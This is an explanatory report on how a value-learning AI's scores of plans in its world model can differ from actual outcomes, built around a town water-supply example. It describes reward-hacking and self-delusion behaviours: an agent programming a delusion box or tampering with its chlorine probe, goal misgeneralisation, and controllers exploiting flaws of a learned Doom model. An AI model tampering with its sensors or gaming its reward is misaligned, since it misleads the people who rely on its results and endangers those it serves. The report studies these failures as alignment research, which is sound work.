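# The gap between what is good in a value-learning AI's model of the world and what is good in the actual world

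## How a value-learning AI judges outcomes, and why it judges them in a model

A value-learning AI gets its goals from evidence about what people want, such as their choices, ratings or written statements, instead of from a goal that a programmer fixed by hand. To act on these goals, the AI has to compare futures that have not happened yet, so it compares them in a world model, an internal description of how the world is and how it responds to actions. For each plan it considers, the AI predicts where the plan would lead in the modelled world and scores that result by the values it has learned. It then carries out the plan with the best score. The consequences occur in the actual world, where a plan that scored well by every standard the AI has learned can still turn out badly for people. How large this gap can grow is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do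 what people intend.

Suppose an AI runs a town's water supply. It controls the pumps, the valves and the chlorine dose, and it reads probes in the pipes that measure chlorine and cloudiness. It has a record of the residents' choices rather than a written list of what they value. They buy filters when the tap water turns brown, run the tap for a while after repairs, and pay more for houses on the newer main. The AI has correctly learned from these choices that the residents want clean water.

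### The parts

A policy is a rule that fixes what the AI does in each situation, such as "raise the chlorine dose when the water turns cloudy". The usual frame for comparing policies is the Markov decision process, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025). It includes the states of the environment and the actions the AI can take. Transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99 per day, clean water a hundred days from now counts about 37 per cent as much as clean water today.

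A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it can score a whole history of events, and the agent computes the score itself. In the work on delusion discussed below, reward is a signal that the agent receives from outside, and much of the argument depends on that difference.

Since the AI rarely knows what an action will do, it ranks actions by expected value, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities in its world model. If flushing the main tonight has a 90 per cent chance of giving clean water (score 1) and a 10 per cent chance of bursting a pipe (score 0), its expected value is 0.9. Waiting is certain to score 0.8, so the AI ranks flushing higher.

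World models vary widely in scope. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives the example of a self-driving car whose model includes roads, kerbs, cyclists and traffic signals, but nothing about the office where the passenger gets out. Human engineers designed most of that model, and the passenger's model of the world includes everything in it. Hibbard expects later systems to learn models too large for any person to check.

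Many of the quantities that matter in a model are latent variables, which the AI must infer because it never observes them directly. The probes in the town sit in the pipes, so the purity of the water in a kitchen glass is latent. The residents' health and preferences are latent too.

### Learning what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi (2018) define it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy would be optimal. There are many of them (a reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal), so a method needs further assumptions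 to settle on one. It also needs a world model. An AI can treat a resident's purchase of a filter as evidence that the resident wants clean water only if it knows what filters do and what the resident expected this one to do. If it is mistaken about either, it may learn the wrong values.

The technique now works on language models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a small classifier to tell 4,000 demonstration answers from a model's own answers. The classifier used eight features, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness and answer length, and its score became the reward. A small open model trained only to imitate the demonstrations beat its original version in 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Further training on the inferred reward raised the figure to 85.8 per cent. Although the title refers to humans,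 the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, and another AI model judged the comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can yield a usable reward, but much weaker evidence that the reward captures what people value.

Human ratings are the other main source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. A common assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A leads by 2 points, it is 88 per cent. Sun and van der Schaar explain that when a language model writes, every component of the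 problem is known except the reward, which therefore has to come from data. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. The world model is therefore exact for text alone. The effects become uncertain once somebody follows the advice or the system sends a command to a pump, and a rater who saw only the text had to guess at them.

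The AI assistants of 2026 combine learned rewards with written statements of values. Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), a long document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends. Anthropic says the document plays "a crucial role" in training. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Such assistants are value-learning AIs in that their goals come from ratings and written statements, but they fit the term only loosely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, practitioners mostly aim at performance on specific skills and do not measure how well a system matches specific values. The basic training recipe also has no separate component that lists possible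 futures and scores them.

### From reward signals to scores over a model

An agent that maximises a reward signal may have easier ways to raise the number it receives than doing the work behind it. Ring and Orseau formalised this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a device called the delusion box. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces true observations, and a box between it and the agent. As part of its action, the agent can program the box to replace the true observations with any others. In the town, the agent could do the same by lowering the chlorine probe into a jar of clean water, which would make every reading perfect whatever came out of the taps.

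Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. A reward-maximising agent assigns some probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄, out of a maximum of 1, from honest work. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box, if it exists, gives a reward of 1 at every step. Refusing it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work will use it by the time it is about 91 per cent sure that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make it as sure as necessary.

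Changing the agent's goal helps little if the goal still refers to observations. An agent whose goal is a pattern of observations programs the box to display that pattern. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation programs the box to display a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it can learn more from the inner environment than from observations it fabricates. Ring and Orseau argued for these results, in several cases without a full proof, but the reward case needs little more than the arithmetic above.

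Daniel Dewey drew a more general conclusion in the same year. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is always to maximise expected reward, which does not match human goals, and that powerful reinforcement learners will therefore often work at cross-purposes to people. His alternative, the value learner, starts out uncertain about which utility function is the right one. Its designers specify what counts as evidence on the question, and the agent maximises expected utility across the candidates:

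$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here h is a possible full history of interaction, including everything that has happened so far, and U is a candidate utility function. The formula keeps the AI's beliefs about what will happen, P(h | a), separate from its beliefs about what is worth having, P(U | h), and the AI can be wrong about what will happen even if it is right about what is worth having.

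Dewey's formula leaves open what a utility function should be about. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2011; journal publication 2012) proposed that it should be about the state of the learned world model. Hibbard began with the example of his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from his mental picture of them that they were reasonably happy. A person who cares about the dogs in this way has a reason to avoid anything that would corrupt the picture. Hibbard's construction has an artificial agent judge outcomes in the same way.

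1. The agent infers a model. From its history h of actions and observations, it picks the program q that maximises P(h | q)·ρ(q), where P(h | q) measures how well the program explains the history and ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|) favours short programs. Call the winner q₀.
2. A matching procedure finds the valued thing in the model. The designers cannot point to a variable in advance, because the model does not exist yet. They supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and the procedure looks for the structure in q₀ that fits it.
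3. The agent scores the model's internal states. Several internal histories z may be compatible with the same observations, so it takes an average weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected sum of discounted utility over the futures that q₀ predicts.

In the town, z includes the purity of the water at the taps. The model also represents the jar and the probe inside it. With the probe in the jar, the AI can no longer match the chlorine dose to the town's water, so the model predicts dirtier tap water and the AI rejects the plan, however good the probe's readings would be.

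Hibbard analysed a small example. The environment has three on-off variables, which follow a fixed pattern except for a 1 per cent chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the variables, can overwrite both readings at will, and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third, hidden one. With unaltered readings, the agent can infer the hidden variable exactly from the previous step. After one step without them, its accuracy falls to 99 per cent, and if it continues without them, its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent. Hibbard proved that this agent never overwrites its readings. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, contains a similar but broader result, that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself.

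Hibbard acknowledged these limits. He showed by example that such agents can avoid delusion, but did not prove this for a broad class of them. The specification in the second step may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it loses this protection.

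In Hibbard's worked example, the hidden variable in the utility function is the one in the agent's model, "rather than the variable in the actual environment", so the score the agent gives an outcome is only as good as its model. Hibbard (2013) accepted this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, with the case of a man who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He treated an accurate model as a basic requirement, since agents without one will fail in far simpler ways than self-delusion. That is a fair response to errors as basic as the man's, but it is less reassuring about errors that leave the AI competent at most of its work.

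In the miniature world, the agent could learn the true model because that model was a short program it could represent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why an AI in the physical world lacks that advantage. The AI is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot store an exact description of that world, and none of the hypotheses it considers is exactly true.

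When the AI must also learn its values, even more of the evaluation takes place in its model. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposes that a first system observe people and learn a model of the world that includes each of them. A second system would then show possible futures to the modelled people, ask each for a score between 0 and 1, and combine the answers. The scores come from the people as they were when the second system began, which removes the system's incentive to change them into people who are easier to please. In the water supply example, modelled residents would inspect modelled water and report that they are satisfied, although no actual resident has tasted the water.

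### Whether trained networks have a world model at all

All of this assumes that the AI has a model of the world in which it scores plans, and current systems might not have one. Engineers usually train a language model or a robot controller until its actions succeed, without writing transition probabilities into it. If training produces only a set of useful responses and no world model, then an error in the model cannot explain the system's failures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a view of this kind in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model.

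Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for sufficiently general agents the doubt is mistaken. They considered an agent that receives a goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as filling the reservoir and then flushing the main. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

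$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. It offers the agent either-or goals and records which branch the agent pursues. A competent agent picks the branch more likely to succeed, so its choices across many goals put upper and lower bounds on the probability. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed some goals completely.

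The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The environment must be finite, its probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must observe it fully. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as a death from poisoned water. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, since Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of that kind need not have learned any transition probabilities. They left open what an agent must know about latent variables, and they noted that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. The theorem therefore does not establish that a 2026 assistant imagines futures and scores them, but it gives reason to doubt that a system could be good at long tasks in general while containing no information about how its world works.

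The result also limits how wrong such a model can be. The more competent an agent is, the more accurate its model must be, which is reassuring. But the bound is loose for rare events. For the same agent with n = 51, it permits an error of about 0.007 in the probability of a transition that happens once in a thousand times, which is nearly seven times the actual probability. An AI could therefore meet this standard of competence in running the town's water while using a model in which a particular contamination never happens.

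## The gap defined, and the three errors that produce it

An AI whose model leaves out a contamination will score some plans too highly. The size of its mistake about a plan is the difference between the plan's average value across the futures in the model, judged by the values the AI has learned, and its average value across the futures that could actually follow, judged by what people value.

Let h be a complete history in the modelled world and w a complete history in the actual world. If the AI follows policy π, these histories have the probabilities P(h | π) and Q(w | π). U is the learned utility function, and V is a function that gives the true value of each actual history. The policy's modelled value M and its actual value A are

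$$M(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h) \qquad\qquad A(\pi) = \sum_w Q(w \mid \pi)\, V(w)$$

The gap is G(π) = M(π) − A(π). If it is positive, the plan is worse than it looks in the model. If it is negative, the AI may pass over a good plan.

U and V score whole histories because some things people care about, such as keeping a promise, depend on the sequence of events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a sum of rewards for separate moments cannot easily express such things.

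### Splitting the gap

U applies to model histories and V to world histories, so comparing them requires a map φ from world histories to model histories. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used such a map for an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of basic things and properties its model uses to describe the world. The agent translates each state of the new ontology back into the old one and applies its original utility function there. Similarly, U(φ(w)) is the score the AI would give an actual history w after describing it in its own terms.

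Some actual histories have no clear match in the model. The AI will still treat such a history as one of the kinds it knows, and φ(w) then stands for that forced reading. Let F be the set of histories that the model's concepts do fit, in the sense that φ has a clear answer and does not lump together histories of different value. The gap is then the sum of three errors:

$$\begin{aligned} G(\pi) = {} & \underbrace{\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,U(h) - \sum_w Q(w \mid \pi)\,U(\varphi(w))}_{\text{prediction error}} \\ & + \underbrace{\sum_{w \in F} Q(w \mid \pi)\,[U(\varphi(w)) - V(w)]}_{\text{inference error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{w \notin F} Q(w \mid \pi)\,[U(\varphi(w)) - V(w)]}_{\text{concept error}} \end{aligned}$$

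This report separates the three errors for clarity. Most research studies one error and assumes the others are absent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two models of how the world responds to actions while the reward stays fixed. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, compare a human and an AI value function over the same set of states. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish the true causal model of an environment from the AI's subjective one, but assume that both contain the same variables, which excludes concept error.

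Suppose the AI in the town considers drawing water from a new river, with these possible results:

| What comes out of the taps | Probability in the model | Actual probability | Learned utility | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water, strongly chlorinated | 0.95 | 0.70 | 10 | 9 |
| Brown water | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear water with dissolved lead | no such case | 0.20 | 10 (treated as clean) | 0 |

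The plan's modelled value is 9.5 and its actual value is 6.3, a gap of 3.2. Brown water is more likely than the model predicts, which accounts for 0.5 of the gap. The residents dislike the taste of chlorine more than the AI has learned, which accounts for 0.7. The remaining 2.0 comes from the lead. The AI formed its concept of clean water from cases in which clear, chlorinated water was also safe to drink, and that concept doesn't settle whether clear but poisonous water counts as clean.

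If the model had included lead and correctly valued it at 0, but had given it a probability of zero, the gap would still be 3.2. Prediction error would then account for 2.5 of it and concept error for none. So the AI's concepts affect how the gap is divided among the errors, but not its total size. The division matters for the remedy, because more measurements can correct a wrong probability only if the model includes the variable that the probability describes.

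Prediction error counts only the mistakes that change the expected score, so a model can be wrong about the colour of every front door in town at no cost. Small mistakes about things that matter can add up over time. A standard result called the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in full, bounds the difference between a policy's values in two decision processes. If the rewards differ by at most ε_R, the next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_P in total for each state and action, and the largest possible reward is R_max, the difference is at most

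$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad V_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. An error of 0.01 in the rewards then adds at most 1 to the difference, while an error of 0.01 in the probabilities can add as much as 49.5. The 49.5 comes from the standard worst-case bound, which is looser than it needs to be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the error in the probabilities.

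Consistent beliefs can still produce wrong predictions. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky. Her bets may satisfy every axiom of Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, even though they imply probabilities that differ from the wheel's. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world, in which the decision-maker can work out the implications of every possible piece of news in advance.

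Inference error can arise when the AI mistakes a means for an end. Residents buy filters to get clean water. An AI that treated the filters as valuable in themselves might give every house a filter and neglect the reservoir. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which even slight confusion of this kind means that the policy that scores best under the learned reward does very badly under the true reward.

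Concept error takes two forms, which the economist Franz Dietrich separates in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2018). A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may have no concept of a tsunami, or he may have the concept but not distinguish a tsunami from the east from one from the west. The coarse concept does no harm if both kinds would cause the same damage. But if he has to choose between an east-coast and a west-coast site, a tsunami would destroy the plant in some cases and spare it in others, and his model treats these cases as the same event. By Dietrich's definition, an agent's model can represent an act only if the states that the agent lumps together lead to outcomes that it also lumps together, so the planner's model can represent neither choice. Savage's own account of a small world covers only the second form of error, because he derived the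 small world from a larger one by "neglecting some distinctions between states" (quoted in Gyntelberg and Hansen's *Expected utility theory with "small worlds"*, 2004), not by leaving states out.

The map between the old and new models may also be only probabilistic. De Blanc imagined an agent that believes a corridor has four positions and discovers that it has five. The best map his program found matched the two ends exactly, but assigned the new middle position to each of two old positions with a probability of about one half. This agent wanted to stand at the right-hand end, so the ambiguity did not affect its choice. If it had wanted to stand in the second of the old positions, its best choice would have been the second of the new ones, but standing in the new middle position would have counted as about half a success. Alignment researchers call the broader problem of attaching values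 to the right things in the world the pointers problem.

### What the true value function presupposes

The definition of the gap assumes that V exists. V has to give every possible history a single number, so any two histories can be compared, and in the town it has to combine the interests of all the residents. It also has to share a scale with U. A utility function normally has no fixed zero or unit, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change any choice. Cross and colleagues fix the scale in their simplest framework by setting the worst imaginable outcome to 0 and the best to 1 for both humans and AI.

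Some philosophers hold that no such function exists. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, relies on Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no correct weighting of these values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more moderate claim that utility functions represent human preferences approximately at best. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, and experiments have found incomplete preferences of this kind in actual people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up. If so, there may not yet be a preference for the AI to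 learn about an outcome nobody has considered.

The usual training data hide the problem. Raters normally have to pick one of two answers, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this forces a comparison that people may not be able to make. Observing people's behaviour is not much better, because *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that it rarely shows whether two options are incomparable, equally good or merely hard to judge.

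These objections make the gap less precise, but they do not remove it. If a set of reasonable valuations replaces V, a plan's gap has no definite size where those valuations disagree. But we can still rule out a plan as a mistake if every valuation ranks it below an available alternative. Putting lead in the drinking water for no benefit is such a plan, however one weighs liberty against equality. Spizzirri replies to such proposals that the AI must eventually carry out a single policy, so it has to weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. That is a serious difficulty for choosing among the remaining plans, but it is no reason to doubt that the ones ruled out are bad.

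### Why the order of plans matters more than the size of the gap

Suppose the model gives three water plans the scores 10, 8 and 5, and consider two possible sets of actual values:

| Plan | Score in the model | Actual value, even error | Actual value, uneven error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the mains | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Replace the filters | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Raise the chlorine dose | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The AI flushes the mains in both cases. If the error is even, every score is 3 points too high and the choice is still right. If the error is uneven, the AI has picked the worst of the three plans, which is 5 points worse than replacing the filters. The average gap is 3 points in both cases, so a test that measured only the model's average error would not reveal the difference.

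For a chosen plan a and an alternative b, the loss is

$$A(b) - A(a) = [G(a) - G(b)] - [M(a) - M(b)]$$

The AI therefore does worse than it could have whenever the chosen plan's gap exceeds an alternative's gap by more than the chosen plan's lead over that alternative in the model. Here the gaps are 8 and 1, so they differ by 7, which is more than the lead of 2.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines safety in terms of order for this reason. Two models of the world are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When one of the two is the actual world, such a pair is a value inversion. With the uneven error, flushing the mains forms an inversion with each of the other plans. The paper also proves that inversions are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. But an inversion between the second-best and third-best plans doesn't affect the choice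 while the best plan is available.

A single wrong value can lead an AI to choose the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. Humans assign 0.9 to letting both trains run straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The AI has learned the first three values exactly but assigns 1.0 to the crash, so it turns both trains. Strong optimisation makes such an error more dangerous because it searches for high scores, some of which are high only by mistake. This is the concern behind Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse.

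An error common to all new plans doesn't affect the choice among them, but its size matters when the AI can also leave things alone. Suppose the AI accurately scores the present arrangement at 8.5. With the even error, it would flush the mains because it predicts a score of 10, but the actual score would be 7, and the town would have been better off had it done nothing.

### Telling the gap apart from similar failures

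In sensor deception, the AI makes its instruments show good results without producing those results. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, study cases where a system manipulates several measurements at once. The town's AI deceives its sensor if it lowers the chlorine probe into the jar even though its model predicts dirty water at the taps. There is a gap instead if the model predicts clean water at the taps and the water turns out dirty. The AI's behaviour alone may not show which has happened. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that an agent that values its observations acts just like one that values the state of the world, as long as it does not know that it can fool its sensors. People who see only predicted readings face a related difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* starts from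 a system whose predictions show a future that looks good but is actually bad.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Competence distinguishes this from an ordinary breakdown. If the agent had just blundered about after the coin was moved, that would be what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), following Paul Christiano, calls a benign failure.

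The town's north pump might have been running on every training day when the water was clean, so that the AI learned to keep it running. When sewage floods the pump's well, the model correctly predicts foul water, but the AI still runs the pump. The outcome is already bad in the model by the goal the designers trained the AI on, whereas a plan with a large prediction error looks good in the model. This error is harder to distinguish from inference error, because a system that values the pump also has a U that differs from V, but the causes are different. Inference error comes from misreading the evidence about people, while a goal can misgeneralise even if all the feedback was correct. Friedl and colleagues trace this to ambiguous training environments, in which two different goals have the same best policies.

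Distribution shift is a change in the situations a system meets between training and use. It can cause a gap, but either can occur without the other. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable system stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements, so there is a shift but no gap. If the town's pipes had released lead throughout training and the model had never included it, there would be a gap without a shift. Spizzirri adds that new data can in principle correct a shift in frequencies, but not a change in what a concept means. His example is transparency. A system trained to explain itself clearly may later give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, and ratings of clarity cannot reveal the difference.

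A correct model can also lead to a bad result through bad luck. The AI that flushed the main at a 10 per cent risk of bursting a pipe made the right choice if the risk really was 10 per cent, even if the pipe burst. M and A are both averages over everything that could have happened, so one result is weak evidence about the difference between them. In ten flushes at that risk, the chance of at least one burst is 65 per cent, and the chance of four or more is only about 1.3 per cent. A town that saw four or more would have good reason to suspect the model, but a town that can try a plan only once can't check the model this way.

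## Right values, wrong predictions

Suppose the AI in the town has learned exactly what the residents value, and its concepts fit every history that could occur. Inference error and concept error are then zero, so the whole gap is prediction error. An AI can check its predictions against what happens, but its plan can still fail completely, as an experiment with a video game showed in 2018.

### An agent trained inside a copy of a game

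In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, whose reward is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task. The copy and the game have the same goal, so the agent's values are right by construction.

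To build the copy, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use the past and the chosen action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. This second network could run on its own predictions, which made it a playable imitation of the game. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers then trained entirely in the imitation, while an evolutionary algorithm selected the versions that survived longest.

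In some rounds, early controllers moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it, "as if it has superpowers", according to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same experiment. Such moves don't work in the real game. The copy had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches. The search for a high score led the controller into those situations. The controller could also read the copy's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

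Their remedy was to make the copy less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature of the copy | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
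| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| (random play) | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the copy but no better than random play in the game. At 0.10, monsters in the copy could no longer shoot, so almost any policy survived without a clever trick, and the controller had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the copy was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in the copy.

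Scores at the higher temperatures varied a lot between attempts (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556), but a fall from 2,086 to 193 is far too large to be chance. The remedy's weakness is that scores in the copy were highest at the lowest temperature, and only trials in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best of the five. In the town, the equivalent trial would involve people drinking the water.

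Much larger world models still have this problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes it in robot controllers that practise on video generated by a world model. When the video shows a false result, the reward is also false, and training reinforces the movements that led to it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), retelling the Doom case, says that in such training the agent optimises "against the quirks of a neural network".

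### Why a wrong model always misranks something

A better model would make such failures rarer, but it could only rule them out by being right in a very strong sense. Researchers usually define model exploitation by the size of the scores. In *RENEW* (2026), for example, a policy exploits a model when it finds transitions that the model misestimates and earns returns there that do not carry over to the true environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* looks for value inversions instead. With J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π if the world follows the transition model T, an inversion between T and T′ is a pair of policies π and π′ with

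$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Both models have the same reward function, so this is the case of right values and wrong predictions. Two models are not exploitable if either is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, as the Doom copy nearly did at its lowest temperature. They are also not exploitable if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. By Theorem 1 of the paper, every other pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough. The set is rich enough if it contains some policy from which the AI can slightly change the probability of each action in each state, in any combination, without leaving the set.

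The proof treats these probabilities as knobs.

1. In a world with finitely many states, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations. The value of a policy is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the knob settings. It changes smoothly, and at every setting it has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest.
2. Take the gradients of the two models at the same policy. Unless they point in exactly the same direction, there is some way of turning the knobs that raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders.
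3. Suppose instead that the gradients point in the same direction throughout some small region. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, the agreement extends from that region to all policies. If the knobs now move so that the value in one model stays constant, the value in the other stays constant as well. Each value is then a rising function of the other, and the models are equivalent.

A model can correctly predict that each of two measures helps and still predict a gain from a change that causes a loss. Suppose the town's AI can adjust the probability that it flushes the mains and the probability that it raises the chlorine dose when the water turns cloudy. For each added percentage point, its model predicts a gain of 0.02 from flushing and 0.01 from chlorine, while the actual gains are 0.01 and 0.02. If the AI flushes one point more often and raises the dose one point less often,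 the model predicts a gain of 0.01, but the town suffers a loss of 0.01. To avoid every such inversion, the model would have to correctly predict the relative effects of every pair of adjustments at every setting, which a model learned from data will almost never do.

Restricting the AI to good policies does not rule out inverted pairs. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable value, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. It does not show that the AI will pick the worse policy in an inverted pair, or that doing so would lose much value. In the example above, the loss is a hundredth of a point. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the AI fully observes the state, and no water supply meets these assumptions.

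### Wrong models and wrong rewards

Theorem 1 contains an older result about AIs with the wrong values. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies alike. A proxy made by leaving terms out of the true reward, or by ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, is therefore usually hackable.

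Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles the value. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one affects how often the AI reaches every later state. The gradient argument avoids this problem by comparing two value functions without using why they differ. It therefore applies whether the reward or the model is wrong, and the 2022 theorem follows as a special case.

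Whenever a wrong model makes an AI rank a worse policy π′ above a better policy π, there is a wrong reward that would give an AI with a perfect model the same ranking. One such reward scores each action in each state by how much more often π′ takes it there than π does. So if engineers find that an AI prefers the worse of two policies, they can't tell from that alone whether its predictions or its values are at fault.

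However, false beliefs cannot reproduce every difference between reward functions. Suppose one function gives reward for pressing the left button and another for pressing the right one, wherever the agent is. The two functions assign different values to the policy of always pressing left, but no false belief about what the buttons do could cause that difference, because the buttons' effects never influence the reward.

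The two problems also differ when the AI chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward and any finite list, there is a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses the order of any two. (The 2026 paper corrects the statement by excluding a degenerate case.) *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no such guarantee for transition models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies, of which one earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Every possible transition model ranks these three correctly, so no model can tie any of them, but no model can reverse their order either. Whether a useful guarantee holds for other finite lists is an open question. Inversions are therefore possible when an AI picks from a finite list, but the theorem does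 not make them inevitable.

### How far ahead a wrong model can look

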